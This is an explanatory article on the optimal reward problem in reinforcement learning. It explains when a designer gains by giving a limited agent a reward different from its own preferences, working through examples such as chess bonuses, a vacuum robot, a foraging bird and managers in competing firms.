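# When a designer should give a limited agent a reward that differs from the designer's own preferences

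## The two jobs of a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns or plans its behaviour by maximising a numerical signal called the reward. Designers usually write one reward function and use it both to judge the program and to guide its choice of actions. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated these two uses. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, then worked out when a designer gains by writing a different function for each. His answer depends on the program's limits, because a program that can't fully maximise the reward it receives may do better by its designer's standards when it pursues a different reward.

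### Agents, rewards and returns

In a robot vacuum cleaner, the control program is the *agent*, and everything it deals with, including the carpet and the battery, is the *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* (a bump on the left, battery at 40 per cent) and takes an *action* (turn, drive forward, go back to the dock). The *history* is the record of all observations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that, for each situation, picks an action or assigns probabilities to several actions. The *reward* is a number for each step, say one point per gram of dust collected, and the *return* is the reward accumulated over a whole course of behaviour.

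Designers combine rewards over time into a single quantity, the return. It can be the sum over a fixed period, the average per step, or a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a gram of dust today count for more than a gram next week. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return.

A cleaning robot's reward is computed inside the robot, by a part that someone built to read the dust sensor and turn the reading into a number. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals also arise inside the animal. The reward function is therefore part of the machine, and the designer is free to choose it.

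### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

The *designer's reward*, R_O, is the function that scores outcomes by what the designer wants. (The O stands for "objective reward", Sorg's term.) The *agent's reward*, R, is the function that the designer builds or trains the agent to maximise. R is a *literal reward* if it is the same as R_O and a *non-literal reward* otherwise. In either case, the designer puts the agent into its environment, lets it act on R, and judges the result only by the sum of R_O over the history that follows.

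Sorg illustrates the difference with chess. Suppose a designer wants a program that wins as often as possible. The literal reward would be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including every move before the last. A program that searches four moves ahead would find only zeros for most of the game, so it would have no basis for choosing between moves. A program that learns from finished games would get only one number per game for evaluating dozens of moves. Rewarding the program for capturing the opposing queen as well might help. The designer doesn't care about capturing queens for its own sake, but this reward comes much earlier than the result of the game, and a player who is a queen up usually wins.

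Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning gives the opposite advice about the same game. According to a reader's notes on the passage, *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, the designer should reward only the result, because a program rewarded for a subgoal may reach it at the expense of the real goal.

A made-up example shows that the worry is sound. Suppose a program gets 1 for winning, −1 for losing and a bonus of 0.2 for taking the queen, and it can checkmate now. Checkmating returns 1. If it takes the queen first, and then wins 95 per cent of the time and loses the rest, it returns 0.2 + 0.95 − 0.05 = 1.10 on average. A program that calculates perfectly will take the queen, so its designer will lose one in twenty games that the program could have won at once. But a weak program that would never have found the checkmate has much less to lose from the bonus and may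 have a good deal to gain. The textbook may therefore be right about strong programs, and Sorg about weak ones.

### An idea from evolution

Singh and colleagues drew the distinction in 2009 while writing about animals. In their account, a fitness function takes the place of the designer's reward and scores an animal's whole life by reproductive success. The animal acts on rewards that evolution has given it, rather than maximising fitness directly. Evolution favours whichever reward function leads to the fittest lives, whether or not that function resembles fitness.

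They tested the idea on a simulated creature in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the creature was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst. But functions that made relief from thirst very rewarding kept the creature well watered and poorly fed. Sorg later put an engineer in the place of evolution, as does most work on artificial agents.

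### Why the literal reward is the default

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, remark that researchers seldom ask whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. There are decent reasons for not asking. Writing one reward function is less work than writing two, and Sorg and colleagues call equating the agent's goals with the designer's "a powerful and simple constraint" on design. An agent that could fully maximise any reward would also need only the designer's own reward function, R_O, to achieve the highest expected return by R_O that any behaviour could achieve.

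The case for a non-literal reward therefore rests on *bounded agents*, which cannot maximise the reward they are given because their computation, memory, model or experience is limited.

- An agent with a short planning depth considers only a few future steps before it acts.
- An agent with poor sensors or memory can't tell apart situations that call for different actions, like a vacuum cleaner that confuses the hall with the kitchen.
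- An agent with a crude model of the world mispredicts what its actions will do.
- An agent with little experience runs out of time before it has learned the best behaviour.
- An agent may also have a learning method, or a compressed way of storing what it has learned, that can't arrive at the best policy however long it runs.

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent more mechanically, as one with a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that picks an action from the current state. Every agent built so far fits this definition, because computers have finite capacity. The definition is a bit too broad for choosing a reward, which depends on whether the agent falls short on the task at hand. A noughts-and-crosses program has finite memory but can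 still play perfectly, so its designer gains nothing from a cleverer reward.

Giving an agent a different reward R can help even though, as Sorg notes, an agent that is bad at maximising R_O will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. The designer doesn't need R maximised and cares only how much R_O the agent earns while pursuing R imperfectly. A chess program with a bonus for capturing queens may be mediocre at capturing them and still win more games than it would have won by searching for distant checkmates. Sorg uses the term *optimal reward problem* for choosing, from a set of candidates, the R that leads the agent to earn the most R_O.

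### Three grades of departure

Non-literal rewards differ a lot in how far they stray from the designer's reward.

A reward departs least from the designer's preferences when it keeps the designer's ranking of histories. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does this, because it multiplies every return by that number. The best policy also stays the best, and Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a course on reinforcement learning, uses this fact to scale returns into a convenient range. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also keeps the ranking if all histories have the same number of steps N, because every return then changes by N × c.

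A larger departure from the designer's preferences may change how some histories compare but keep the same policy optimal. The best-known example is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state a score and adds the difference between successive states' scores to the reward.

The largest departure from the designer's preferences changes which policy is best. The queen bonus of 0.2 does this, since a perfect player would lose games to get it. In a simulation of Sorg's, an agent can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and exchange them for fish worth 1. When the agent lives for somewhere between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has time to learn to fish but too little time to benefit from it. The best reward Sorg's search found for those lifetimes is positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish. This even reverses the designer's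 ranking, yet the agent scores slightly better by the designer's own measure than one with the literal reward.

A change to the reward that preserves the whole ranking can still alter what a bounded agent does. Many learning agents keep an estimate of the return from each action and start all the estimates at zero. If the designer lowers every reward until all of them are negative, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the actions it hasn't tried, so the agent explores more. With γ = 0.99, taking just 0.1 off every reward lowers long-run returns by 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10, which has the same effect as starting all the estimates 10 points higher. Sorg therefore searched for the best constant to add to the literal reward before comparing it with the alternatives. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain from a new goal might have come from a lucky starting point.

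### When a constant is not harmless

The equal-length condition matters because many tasks end when the agent reaches some state. If an episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds T × c to the return, and in these tasks T depends on what the agent does.

In a maze with a time limit of 100 steps, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode. Under this literal reward, an agent that leaves after 5 steps gets 10 and one that wanders until time runs out gets nothing. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, leaving after 5 steps gives 15 and wandering gives 100, so the agent stays in the maze. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to exercises in Sutton and Barto's book, derives the same T × c term and adds that in noughts and crosses, a constant bonus would favour wins that take as many turns as possible.

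A negative constant can instead make the agent end the episode too early. Suppose a pit next to the starting square ends the episode with a reward of −5, and the exit is 20 steps away. The literal returns are −5 for the pit and 10 for the exit. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes them to −6 and −10, which makes the pit the better choice. Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the constant then adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which still depends on the episode length T. The constant adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every history only when every episode runs forever.

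### What a reward can express

All of this assumes that R_O exists and that the designer knows it. Sorg states this assumption explicitly and sets aside designers who misstate their preferences, such as one whose self-driving car uses the hard shoulder because nobody thought to penalise it. Even when the designer's preferences are clear, a reward function must also be able to express them.

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the ranking if and only if five conditions hold.

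- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: if the designer prefers A to B, then he or she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there are some odds at which the designer is indifferent between B and a gamble on A or C.
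- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

All the axioms except temporal γ-indifference come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that whole histories can be given a score u whose expected value matches the ranking. The change in this score at each step can serve as the agent's reward, but calculating it may require a memory of everything that has happened. Temporal γ-indifference removes this need, because the score then obeys u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) depends on the step t alone. Sorg lets R_O depend on the full history, so for finite histories he could in principle do without this axiom.

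Bowling and colleagues also show that the reward r is unique up to a positive scale factor. A designer can double every reward but cannot, in general, add a constant to each step, because their ranking covers histories of different lengths and a constant changes how long ones compare with short ones. This agrees with what happened in the maze. The result also holds for a designer who observes more than the agent does, such as one who can see the dust under the sofa that the robot's sensors miss.

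Some ordinary wishes fail the conditions. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner wants as much dust removed as possible, subject to an average of at most 10 minutes of noise a day. Plan A removes 50 grams a day with 8 minutes of noise, and plan B removes 90 grams with 12 minutes. The owner picks A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip determines each day whether the robot follows the plan or stays in its dock. The averages fall to 25 grams and 4 minutes for A, and to 45 grams and 6 minutes for B. Both are now within the limit, so the owner picks B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward function reproduces the owner's ranking. Bowling and colleagues make this argument for constrained goals in general.

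A reward can also fail to capture a designer's dislike of risk. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second 0 or 1, and its designer dislikes variation in the total. If that dislike is strong enough, the best choice is always the opposite of the first number, and a reward based only on the latest step can't produce that behaviour. In this case, Bowling and colleagues suggest letting the reward depend on a record of the earlier outcome.

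## The optimal reward problem and the case of an unlimited agent

Sorg writes the solution to the optimal reward problem as a formula:

R* = argmax over R ∈ 𝓡 of E[U_RO(h)], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, M is the environment and G(R) is the agent when it pursues the reward R. M⟨G(R)⟩ is the probability distribution over the histories h that the agent and environment can produce together. U_RO(h) is the return from h measured by the designer's reward R_O. E averages this return over the possible histories, and argmax selects R*, the candidate reward that gives the highest average when this agent pursues it in this environment.

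The agent's reward R appears only inside G(R), so it never counts towards the score.

Take a robot vacuum cleaner with enough battery for two moves. From its dock it can enter the kitchen, a dead end with 1 gram of dust, or the hall, which is clean but leads to a study with 5 grams. One day in five the study door is shut and the robot gets nothing there. The designer's reward is 1 per gram, so the kitchen is worth 1 and the route through the hall is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average. One version of the robot looks a single move ahead. Another looks two moves ahead and knows how often the door is shut. With three candidate rewards, they collect these average amounts of dust:

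| Agent's reward | Looks one move ahead | Looks two moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reward | 1 gram | 4 grams |
| Literal reward, plus 2 for entering the hall | 4 grams | 4 grams |
| Literal reward, plus 6 for entering the kitchen | 1 gram | 1 gram |

With the literal reward, the short-sighted robot sees 1 gram in the kitchen and none in the hall, so it goes to the kitchen. The hall bonus makes it go to the hall instead, where it can see the 4 grams in the study. The designer counts only those 4 grams, not the bonus. The robot that looks two moves ahead would go through the hall without a bonus. A kitchen bonus of 6 would make it choose the kitchen over the study, because 1 + 6 is more than 4.

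R* for the short-sighted robot is therefore the reward with the hall bonus, while the literal reward is just as good for the other robot. R* can also change with the house, how the designer adds up dust over time, and the list of candidate rewards.

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's 2009 version of the problem, an agent faces a range of environments instead of one. Sorg points out that this makes no difference, because a designer can treat the range as a single environment that begins with a random draw. For example, a house where the study door is shut one day in five is equivalent to a random draw between two houses, one with the door shut and one with it open.

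### What the formula guarantees

J(R) is the designer's expected return when the agent pursues R. If the literal reward R_O is one of the candidates, then J(R*) ≥ J(R_O), because R* is the candidate with the highest J. This inequality holds for any agent, even one that discounts future rewards when its designer doesn't. Sorg included the literal reward among the candidates in all his experiments.

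The guarantee is true but nearly trivial. The same argument applies to the size of the robot's wheels, because if the designer considers every size, including the current one, the best can't be worse than the current one. The guarantee doesn't imply that changing the reward brings any gain, and for the robot that looks two moves ahead the gain is zero.

The guarantee also doesn't help anyone find R*. Sorg says designers will have to settle for an approximation in practice. In his simulation with worms and fish, he allowed 39 values for each of three levels of hunger, which makes 59,319 candidate rewards. He estimated J for each by running the agent repeatedly and averaging the designer's return.

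Such estimates vary by chance, and a search tends to pick candidates whose estimates came out too high. Suppose a chess program wins 50 per cent of its games on average with the literal reward, and a designer tests twenty alternatives that each win 48 per cent on average. If every alternative plays 100 games, the best will typically win about 57. A designer who trusts that number will replace the literal reward with a worse one. The usual remedy is to test the winner again on fresh runs. In a later experiment, Sorg chose rewards using runs of 10,000 steps and then measured them over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

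The guarantee also holds only for the environment in the formula. In a house where the hall leads to an empty cupboard, the short-sighted robot would collect 1 gram with the literal reward and nothing with the hall bonus.

### Four agents

Sorg compares four agents to determine when the gain can be positive. He separates the reward from the agent's other settings, such as its planning depth, its learning rate and the kind of program it is. A designer with limited computing power can choose those settings only from a restricted set, while a designer with no limits could choose any mapping from histories to actions. In each case the designer may keep the literal reward or pick the best candidate reward, and makes the remaining choices as well as possible.

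| | Limited agent | Unlimited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reward | A | B |
| Best candidate reward | C | D |

Part of the ranking follows from the definitions. B does at least as well as A, because a designer without limits could still choose the limited agent. C does at least as well as A, because the literal reward is among the candidates. For the same reasons, D does at least as well as both B and C. The definitions don't determine whether B is better than C.

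Sorg also claims that B and D do equally well, so an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. If nothing beats B, then C, the limited agent with the designed reward, can at most match B, the unlimited agent with the literal one. The short-sighted robot collects 1 gram as agent A and 4 grams as agent C, which matches the 4 grams collected by the robot that looks two moves ahead.

The difference between B and A is what the designer loses because of the agent's limits. Sorg says that a reward *mitigates* those limits when it recovers some of this loss, that is, when C does strictly better than A. He expects this to happen in many environments, but it can't be proved from the definitions alone and has to be shown by experiment.

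The no-gain claim also limits how much a different reward can help. C can't do better than B, so the gain from A to C can't be larger than the loss from B to A. This limit shrinks as the designer's computers improve and A gets closer to B. In one of Sorg's experiments, the gain disappears once the agent can plan as far ahead as the task requires. But the gain needn't shrink steadily as planning improves. An agent that can barely plan may be unable to use any reward, so a somewhat better planner may gain more from a new reward.

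The 2010 version by Sorg and colleagues had six agents. The two additional agents used whatever settings their designer preferred, since finding the best settings within a realistic budget is usually impossible. Sorg later dropped them because a single fixed choice of settings is a very small restricted set. That is correct by definition, but the distinction matters for interpreting the experiments, which mostly hold the other settings fixed. If a new reward improves a chess program that searches four moves ahead, but the same computer could have searched six, the deeper search might have provided some of the improvement without a change to the reward.

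In 2010 Sorg and colleagues offered the no-gain claim as a conjecture. Their notation compares the best limited agent with the unlimited one, which looks like a slip, because the reason they gave only makes sense for a comparison between the two unlimited agents. A year later Sorg stated the claim outright, explaining that an unlimited agent with the literal reward is already optimal by the designer's standard.

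### Why an unlimited agent should gain nothing

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- The agent can carry out any mapping from histories to actions.
- The agent maximises the designer's own return.
- The environment responds to what the agent does, and not to what it wants.

If the environment responds only to actions, each policy has one expected return for the designer, regardless of which reward led the agent to adopt it. Some policy has the highest expected return, and an agent that can carry out every policy and maximises the designer's return will carry out that one. A different reward might lead to the same policy or an equally good one, but not to a better one. It follows from these premises that the designer can't gain by giving an unlimited agent a different reward.

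The ability to carry out any mapping involves much more than computing power. If a robot with an infinitely fast processor wrongly believes the study door is always shut, it will calculate perfectly and still go to the kitchen. The unlimited agent in Sorg's comparison doesn't make this kind of mistake, because it is the best possible mapping for its environment. In a maze that never changes, the best mapping goes straight to the exit on its first attempt, without exploring. An agent that still has to learn the maze is limited in this sense, however fast it computes.

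The premise about the designer's return can fail even when the agent is excellent at maximising. Sorg mentions the common case of designers who use Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action. They have it discount future rewards because in many environments its estimates won't stabilise otherwise, but they judge the result by the undiscounted total. Suppose the robot that looks two moves ahead multiplies the second move's reward by 0.2. The study is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to it, so it chooses the gram in the kitchen. A bonus of 2 for entering the hall corrects this. Removing the discount would too, but Sorg notes that the type of agent often determines how it adds up rewards over time. He would presumably count this as another limit on the designer's choice of agent, though an odd one, since the robot maximises exactly what it was told to.

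The premise about the environment is part of Sorg's definitions, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend on the history and the latest action, but not on the agent's reward. But if someone kept the study locked to any robot whose reward function lacked a penalty for scratching furniture, two robots could take the same route and never scratch anything, and only the one with the penalty would get the 5 grams. This is unlikely with vacuum cleaners, whose code people rarely inspect, but more likely among competitors, who take a great interest in each other's goals.

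### Two firms and their managers

In what economists call *strategic delegation*, an owner hires a manager to pursue a goal other than the owner's, in order to change how a rival behaves. The owner corresponds to the designer and the manager to the agent. Economists began applying the idea to competition between firms in the 1980s. According to Fanti, Gori and Sodini's *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, John Vickers considered in 1985 a manager whose pay depends on profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) instead combined profit and sales revenue. The two arrangements are equivalent when the cost per unit is constant, because both make the manager act as if each unit cost less to produce than it does.

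Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units that both firms sell. The two managers choose their quantities at the same time. If the rival sells q₂, a manager who sells q₁ makes a profit of

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂),

which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The rival's best quantity is likewise (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm sells 4 units. The profit per unit is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each owner earns 16.

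Now suppose the first owner, who still cares only about profit, tells the manager to maximise profit plus 3 for every unit sold, and the rival knows this. The first manager's best quantity becomes (15 − q₂)/2, while the rival's is still (12 − q₁)/2. Solving both gives q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 3. Profit per unit falls to 3, and the rival earns 9, but the first owner earns 6 × 3 = 18, which is more than when the manager maximised profit alone.

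The bonus needn't make the manager more expensive, because Fershtman and Judd have the owner adjust the fixed part of the salary until total pay equals what the manager could earn elsewhere. With a bonus of b per unit, the first owner's profit is 16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9, which rises from 16 with no bonus to a peak of 18 when b is 3, then falls back to 16 when b is 6.

The manager calculates perfectly in both cases, so the example doesn't depend on any weakness in the manager. The bonus works because the rival expects a manager who likes selling to sell 6 units, and sells less itself to protect the price. A manager who cared only about profit would also like to promise 6 units, but the rival wouldn't believe the promise, because it knows that if it cut back to 3, the manager's profit-maximising quantity would be (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5.

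### When the rival can't see the goal

If the rival can't observe the manager's goal, the gain disappears. A rival who assumes that the first manager maximises profit will sell 4 units. The manager with the bonus then sells (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5, profit per unit falls to 2.5, and the owner earns 13.75 instead of the 16 she would earn without the bonus.

If the rival only suspects a bonus and cuts back to 3 units just in case, the owner does best by secretly having no bonus, since a manager who maximises profit would sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25. A rival who anticipates this won't cut back. In this one-off game, at least, a hidden goal can't make the rival cut back the way a known one can.

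Fershtman and Judd assume that the managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms seldom change such contracts, so rivals would learn them from repeated dealings, and that each owner wants the contract to be known. Fanti and colleagues add that many codes of corporate governance require firms to disclose managers' contracts, and that more than 50 countries had such codes by the end of 2005. The assumption seems reasonable for large public companies but less so for a family firm.

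The timing of the choices also matters. Suppose the first manager sells before the rival does, and the rival sees the quantity. A manager who maximises profit will now choose 6 units without any bonus, because the rival will respond with 3 and the profit will be 18. The literal reward is good enough here because the rival is reacting to an action. The no-gain argument fails when the two choose at the same time, because the rival then has to predict the first manager's action and can use the manager's goal to do it.

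By the same reasoning, a firm gains from having its manager maximise something other than profit when it has a few rivals and they watch one another. Fershtman and Judd find that a firm without competitors should have its manager maximise profit, if there are no other problems between owner and manager, and that the distortion shrinks toward zero as the number of competing firms grows.

### Why a goal and not an order

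The owner could also get the 18 by ordering the manager to sell exactly 6 units, provided the rival knew about the order. Fershtman and Judd admit that this weakens the case for bonuses when everybody can predict demand. They answer that owners usually can't predict demand, and that they hire managers partly to respond to conditions as they arise.

Suppose the 12 in the example could turn out to be 9 or 15, with equal chances, and both managers find out which before they choose. If both maximise profit, each firm earns 9 or 25, an average of 17. If the first manager is ordered to sell 6 units, the first firm earns 9 or 27, an average of 18. If the first manager has the bonus of 3 instead, the manager sells 5 units when demand is low and 7 when it is high, and the firm earns 10 or 28, an average of 19. The bonus earns the most because it influences the rival, which the pure profit goal doesn't,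 and lets the manager adapt to demand, which the order doesn't.

### When both owners do it

The rival's owner can of course play the same game. The table shows what each owner earns, with the first owner's profit first:

| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager gets a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First manager maximises profit | 16 and 16 | 9 and 18 |
| First manager gets a bonus of 3 | 18 and 9 | 10 and 10 |

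Each owner does better with the bonus whatever the rival does, earning 18 instead of 16 if the rival doesn't use it and 10 instead of 9 if the rival does. But when both use it, they earn 10 each instead of the 16 they would have earned without it. If the owners can choose the size of their bonuses, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives each firm a bonus of 2.4, sales of 4.8 and a profit of 11.52. Fanti and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Buyers benefit, because the firms sell more at a lower price.

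The advice reverses when firms compete on price instead of quantity. Fershtman and Judd study this case with firms that sell somewhat different products. If one firm is known to keep its prices high, the other can raise its own. Each owner therefore penalises the manager for sales, and both firms earn higher profits than if their managers had maximised profit. Whether the owner should reward or penalise sales thus depends on how the rival reacts.

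The outcome also depends on which goals the designer can choose from. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that if owners have enough power to shape their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether the managers compete in prices or quantities. In simple cases, owners have enough power if they can make a manager's goal a combination of the firm's own profit and its rival's.

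### What this means for the no-gain claim

Of the four agents, B is the profit-maximising manager, who earns 16, and D is the equally capable manager with the bonus, who earns 18. So a designer can gain from a separate reward because the agent is limited or because others react to the agent's goal.

In this setting, a limited agent can also do better for the designer than an unlimited agent that shares the designer's goal. Suppose a manager can't do arithmetic and always sells 6 units. If the rival knows this, the firm earns 18 when demand is predictable, more than it would earn with a brilliant manager who wants only profit. A designer who removed the limitation without changing the manager's goal would lose money.

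Sorg's claim holds under his own definitions because they exclude environments that react to the agent's reward. He also excluded such reactions from his experiments. When he tested his methods on the board game Othello, he fixed the opponent in advance, which made the game a single-agent problem. He left the design of rewards for several interacting agents to future work, which he expected to require game theory.

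A University of Michigan project later studied two agents that both cooperate and compete. According to its report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, automatically learned rewards led the agents to specialise in environments where that was useful and to learn similar skills where it wasn't. Because the agents had limited computing power, this result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from making up for their limits and how much came from their responses to each other.

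## Limits on planning and on the agent's model of the world

A corridor has six squares, numbered 0 to 5, with food on square 5. An agent starts on square 0, knows the map, and can move left or right. If it moves left from square 0, it stays where it is. The agent considers only its next k moves, where k is its planning depth. If it can reach the food within k moves, it takes the shortest route, because it prefers food sooner. Otherwise both moves look equally good, and it picks one at random.

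With the literal reward, which pays only for the food, the agent wanders until it is k squares from the food and then walks straight there. Let tᵢ be the average number of moves a wandering agent needs to get from square i to square i + 1. On square 0 half of its moves hit the wall, so t₀ = 2. On any later square it spends one move, and half the time that move takes it back a square, so it has to return and try again. This gives tᵢ = 1 + ½(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ), or tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + 2. The averages are therefore 2, 4, 6 and so on, and crossing the first n squares takes n(n + 1) moves. The agent wanders across 5 − k squares and then needs k more moves, so on average it reaches the food in

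(5 − k)(6 − k) + k moves.

Now suppose the designer adds a small bonus for every square the agent enters for the first time. An agent that looks even one move ahead always goes right, because only the square to its right is new, and it reaches the food in 5 moves. A weaker alternative is a single bonus for the first visit to square 2.

| Planning depth | Literal reward | Bonus for every new square | Bonus for square 2 only |
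|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither bonus helps at depth 0, because the agent doesn't consider the outcome of any move and so can't respond to any reward. Neither helps at depth 5, because the agent sees the food from the start. At depths k from 1 to 4, the bonus for new squares saves (5 − k)² moves, so it saves the most at depth 1. The bonus for square 2 saves the most at depths 2 and 3, because an agent with depth 1 has to reach square 1 by chance before it notices the bonus, and an agent with depth 4 hardly needs it.

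### Planning depth in a foraging world

Sorg and colleagues ran a similar test with food that is replaced when eaten. A simulated bird lives in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, joined at the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step. The bird sees its own location and the worm's. It learns what its actions do by counting how often each result follows, and assumes that an action it has never tried has no effect.

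The bird needs six moves to get from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one. Eating takes another step, and the reward arrives on the step after that, so the bird has to look eight steps ahead to foresee every worm. If it plans fewer steps ahead and has the literal reward, it moves at random whenever the worm is too far away to foresee.

A bonus for new squares would soon run out in a world of nine squares. The researchers instead used an *inverse-recency* reward, which pays the bird for doing what it hasn't done lately:

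R = β_O × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, and the two β's are weights the designer chooses. The second term is 0 for an action the bird took on the previous step, 0.5 for one it last took 2 steps ago, and 0.9 for one it last took 10 steps ago. Every action becomes attractive again if the bird goes long enough without taking it, so the bird never stops exploring.

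Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird moved at random whatever its reward, and from depth 8 up the literal reward produced the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the bird collected more worms with the designed reward than with the literal one. At some of these depths, it collected at least as many as it did with the literal reward and two more steps of look-ahead.

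They suggest that the same pattern should hold for other limits, with the gain largest at some intermediate level and close to zero at both ends. In another of their experiments, an agent had to swing up a two-jointed robot arm called Acrobot, and was limited by how coarsely it divided up the arm's angles and speeds. Rewarding it for the height of the arm's tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent couldn't use the information. But the gain didn't disappear at the finest resolution they tried, so this experiment supports the pattern only at the coarse end.

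### Which rewards the designer can choose from

The two bonuses in the corridor peaked at different depths, so the size of the gain and the depth at which it peaks depend on the candidate rewards as well as on the agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis found the same in the foraging world in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. They adjusted the reward while the bird foraged. After each step, their program calculated which small changes to the reward's weights would have made the bird's recent actions more likely. It then made those changes in proportion to the designer's reward that followed, so actions that led to worms became more common.

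One experiment compared two sets of candidate rewards in a version of the world where one move in ten goes astray and looking 7 steps ahead is enough. One set had 324 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of situation and action. The other had four weights: one for eating, one for a constant, and two for recency. With the 324 numbers, birds that looked ahead anywhere from 1 to 7 steps approached the best possible score within 5,000 steps. With the four weights, birds that looked fewer than 4 steps ahead ended with lower scores, but those that looked 4 to 6 steps ahead learned faster.

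A reward with 324 numbers can specify exactly what the bird should do in each situation, so a bird that looks one step ahead needs no further planning. The recency reward only encourages the bird to keep moving around, so it has to plan everything else itself. A very detailed reward can therefore help the weakest planners most, while a general one is more useful to planners that look far enough ahead to use it.

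### Food the agent can't see

In the next experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see the worm until standing on it. The table gives the average number of worms per step in this world and in two others, described below, where the difficulty comes from the bird's model. The last column gives a stronger agent's results for comparison.

| World | Random moves | Literal reward | Designed reward | Comparison agent |
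|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (remembers where it has looked) |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best agent that avoids the room) |
| Windy World | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best agent that avoids the fan) |

When the food was hidden, the bird with the literal reward averaged fewer than two worms per run of 200,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200.

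The literal reward did worse than chance because the bird planned carefully with a model that treats its current observation as everything there is to know about the world. The next worm is certain to be somewhere other than where the bird found the last one, but the model can't represent that fact. Suppose the bird finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its records show that walking to that spot has produced a worm once in one attempt, so it steps away and comes back. After one failure its estimate of the chance of finding a worm there falls to 1 in 2, and after 99 failures to 1 in 100. This is still higher than its estimate for the other corridors, where it has never found anything. The new worm stays where it is until the bird eats it, so the bird can go on like this for a very long time. A bird that moves at random does better because it leaves the corridor by chance.

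The best reward found for this world had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. If the bird shuttles between two squares, it repeats each action every 2 steps and earns 0.989 × 0.5 ≈ 0.49 per step from the recency term. An action it last took 20 steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94. The difference of 0.45 is about three times the reward for eating a worm, so wrongly expecting a worm doesn't keep the bird in one place, and it moves on to check the other corridors.

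The comparison agent in this world remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal and uses that memory to plan. It eats a worm every 8.7 steps on average, while the bird with the designed reward needs 13.4. Based on the grid's layout, a bird that could always see the worm would need about 6.3. Hiding the food therefore adds about 2.4 steps per worm even for a very good forager, and the simpler model adds another 4.7 for the bird with the designed reward.

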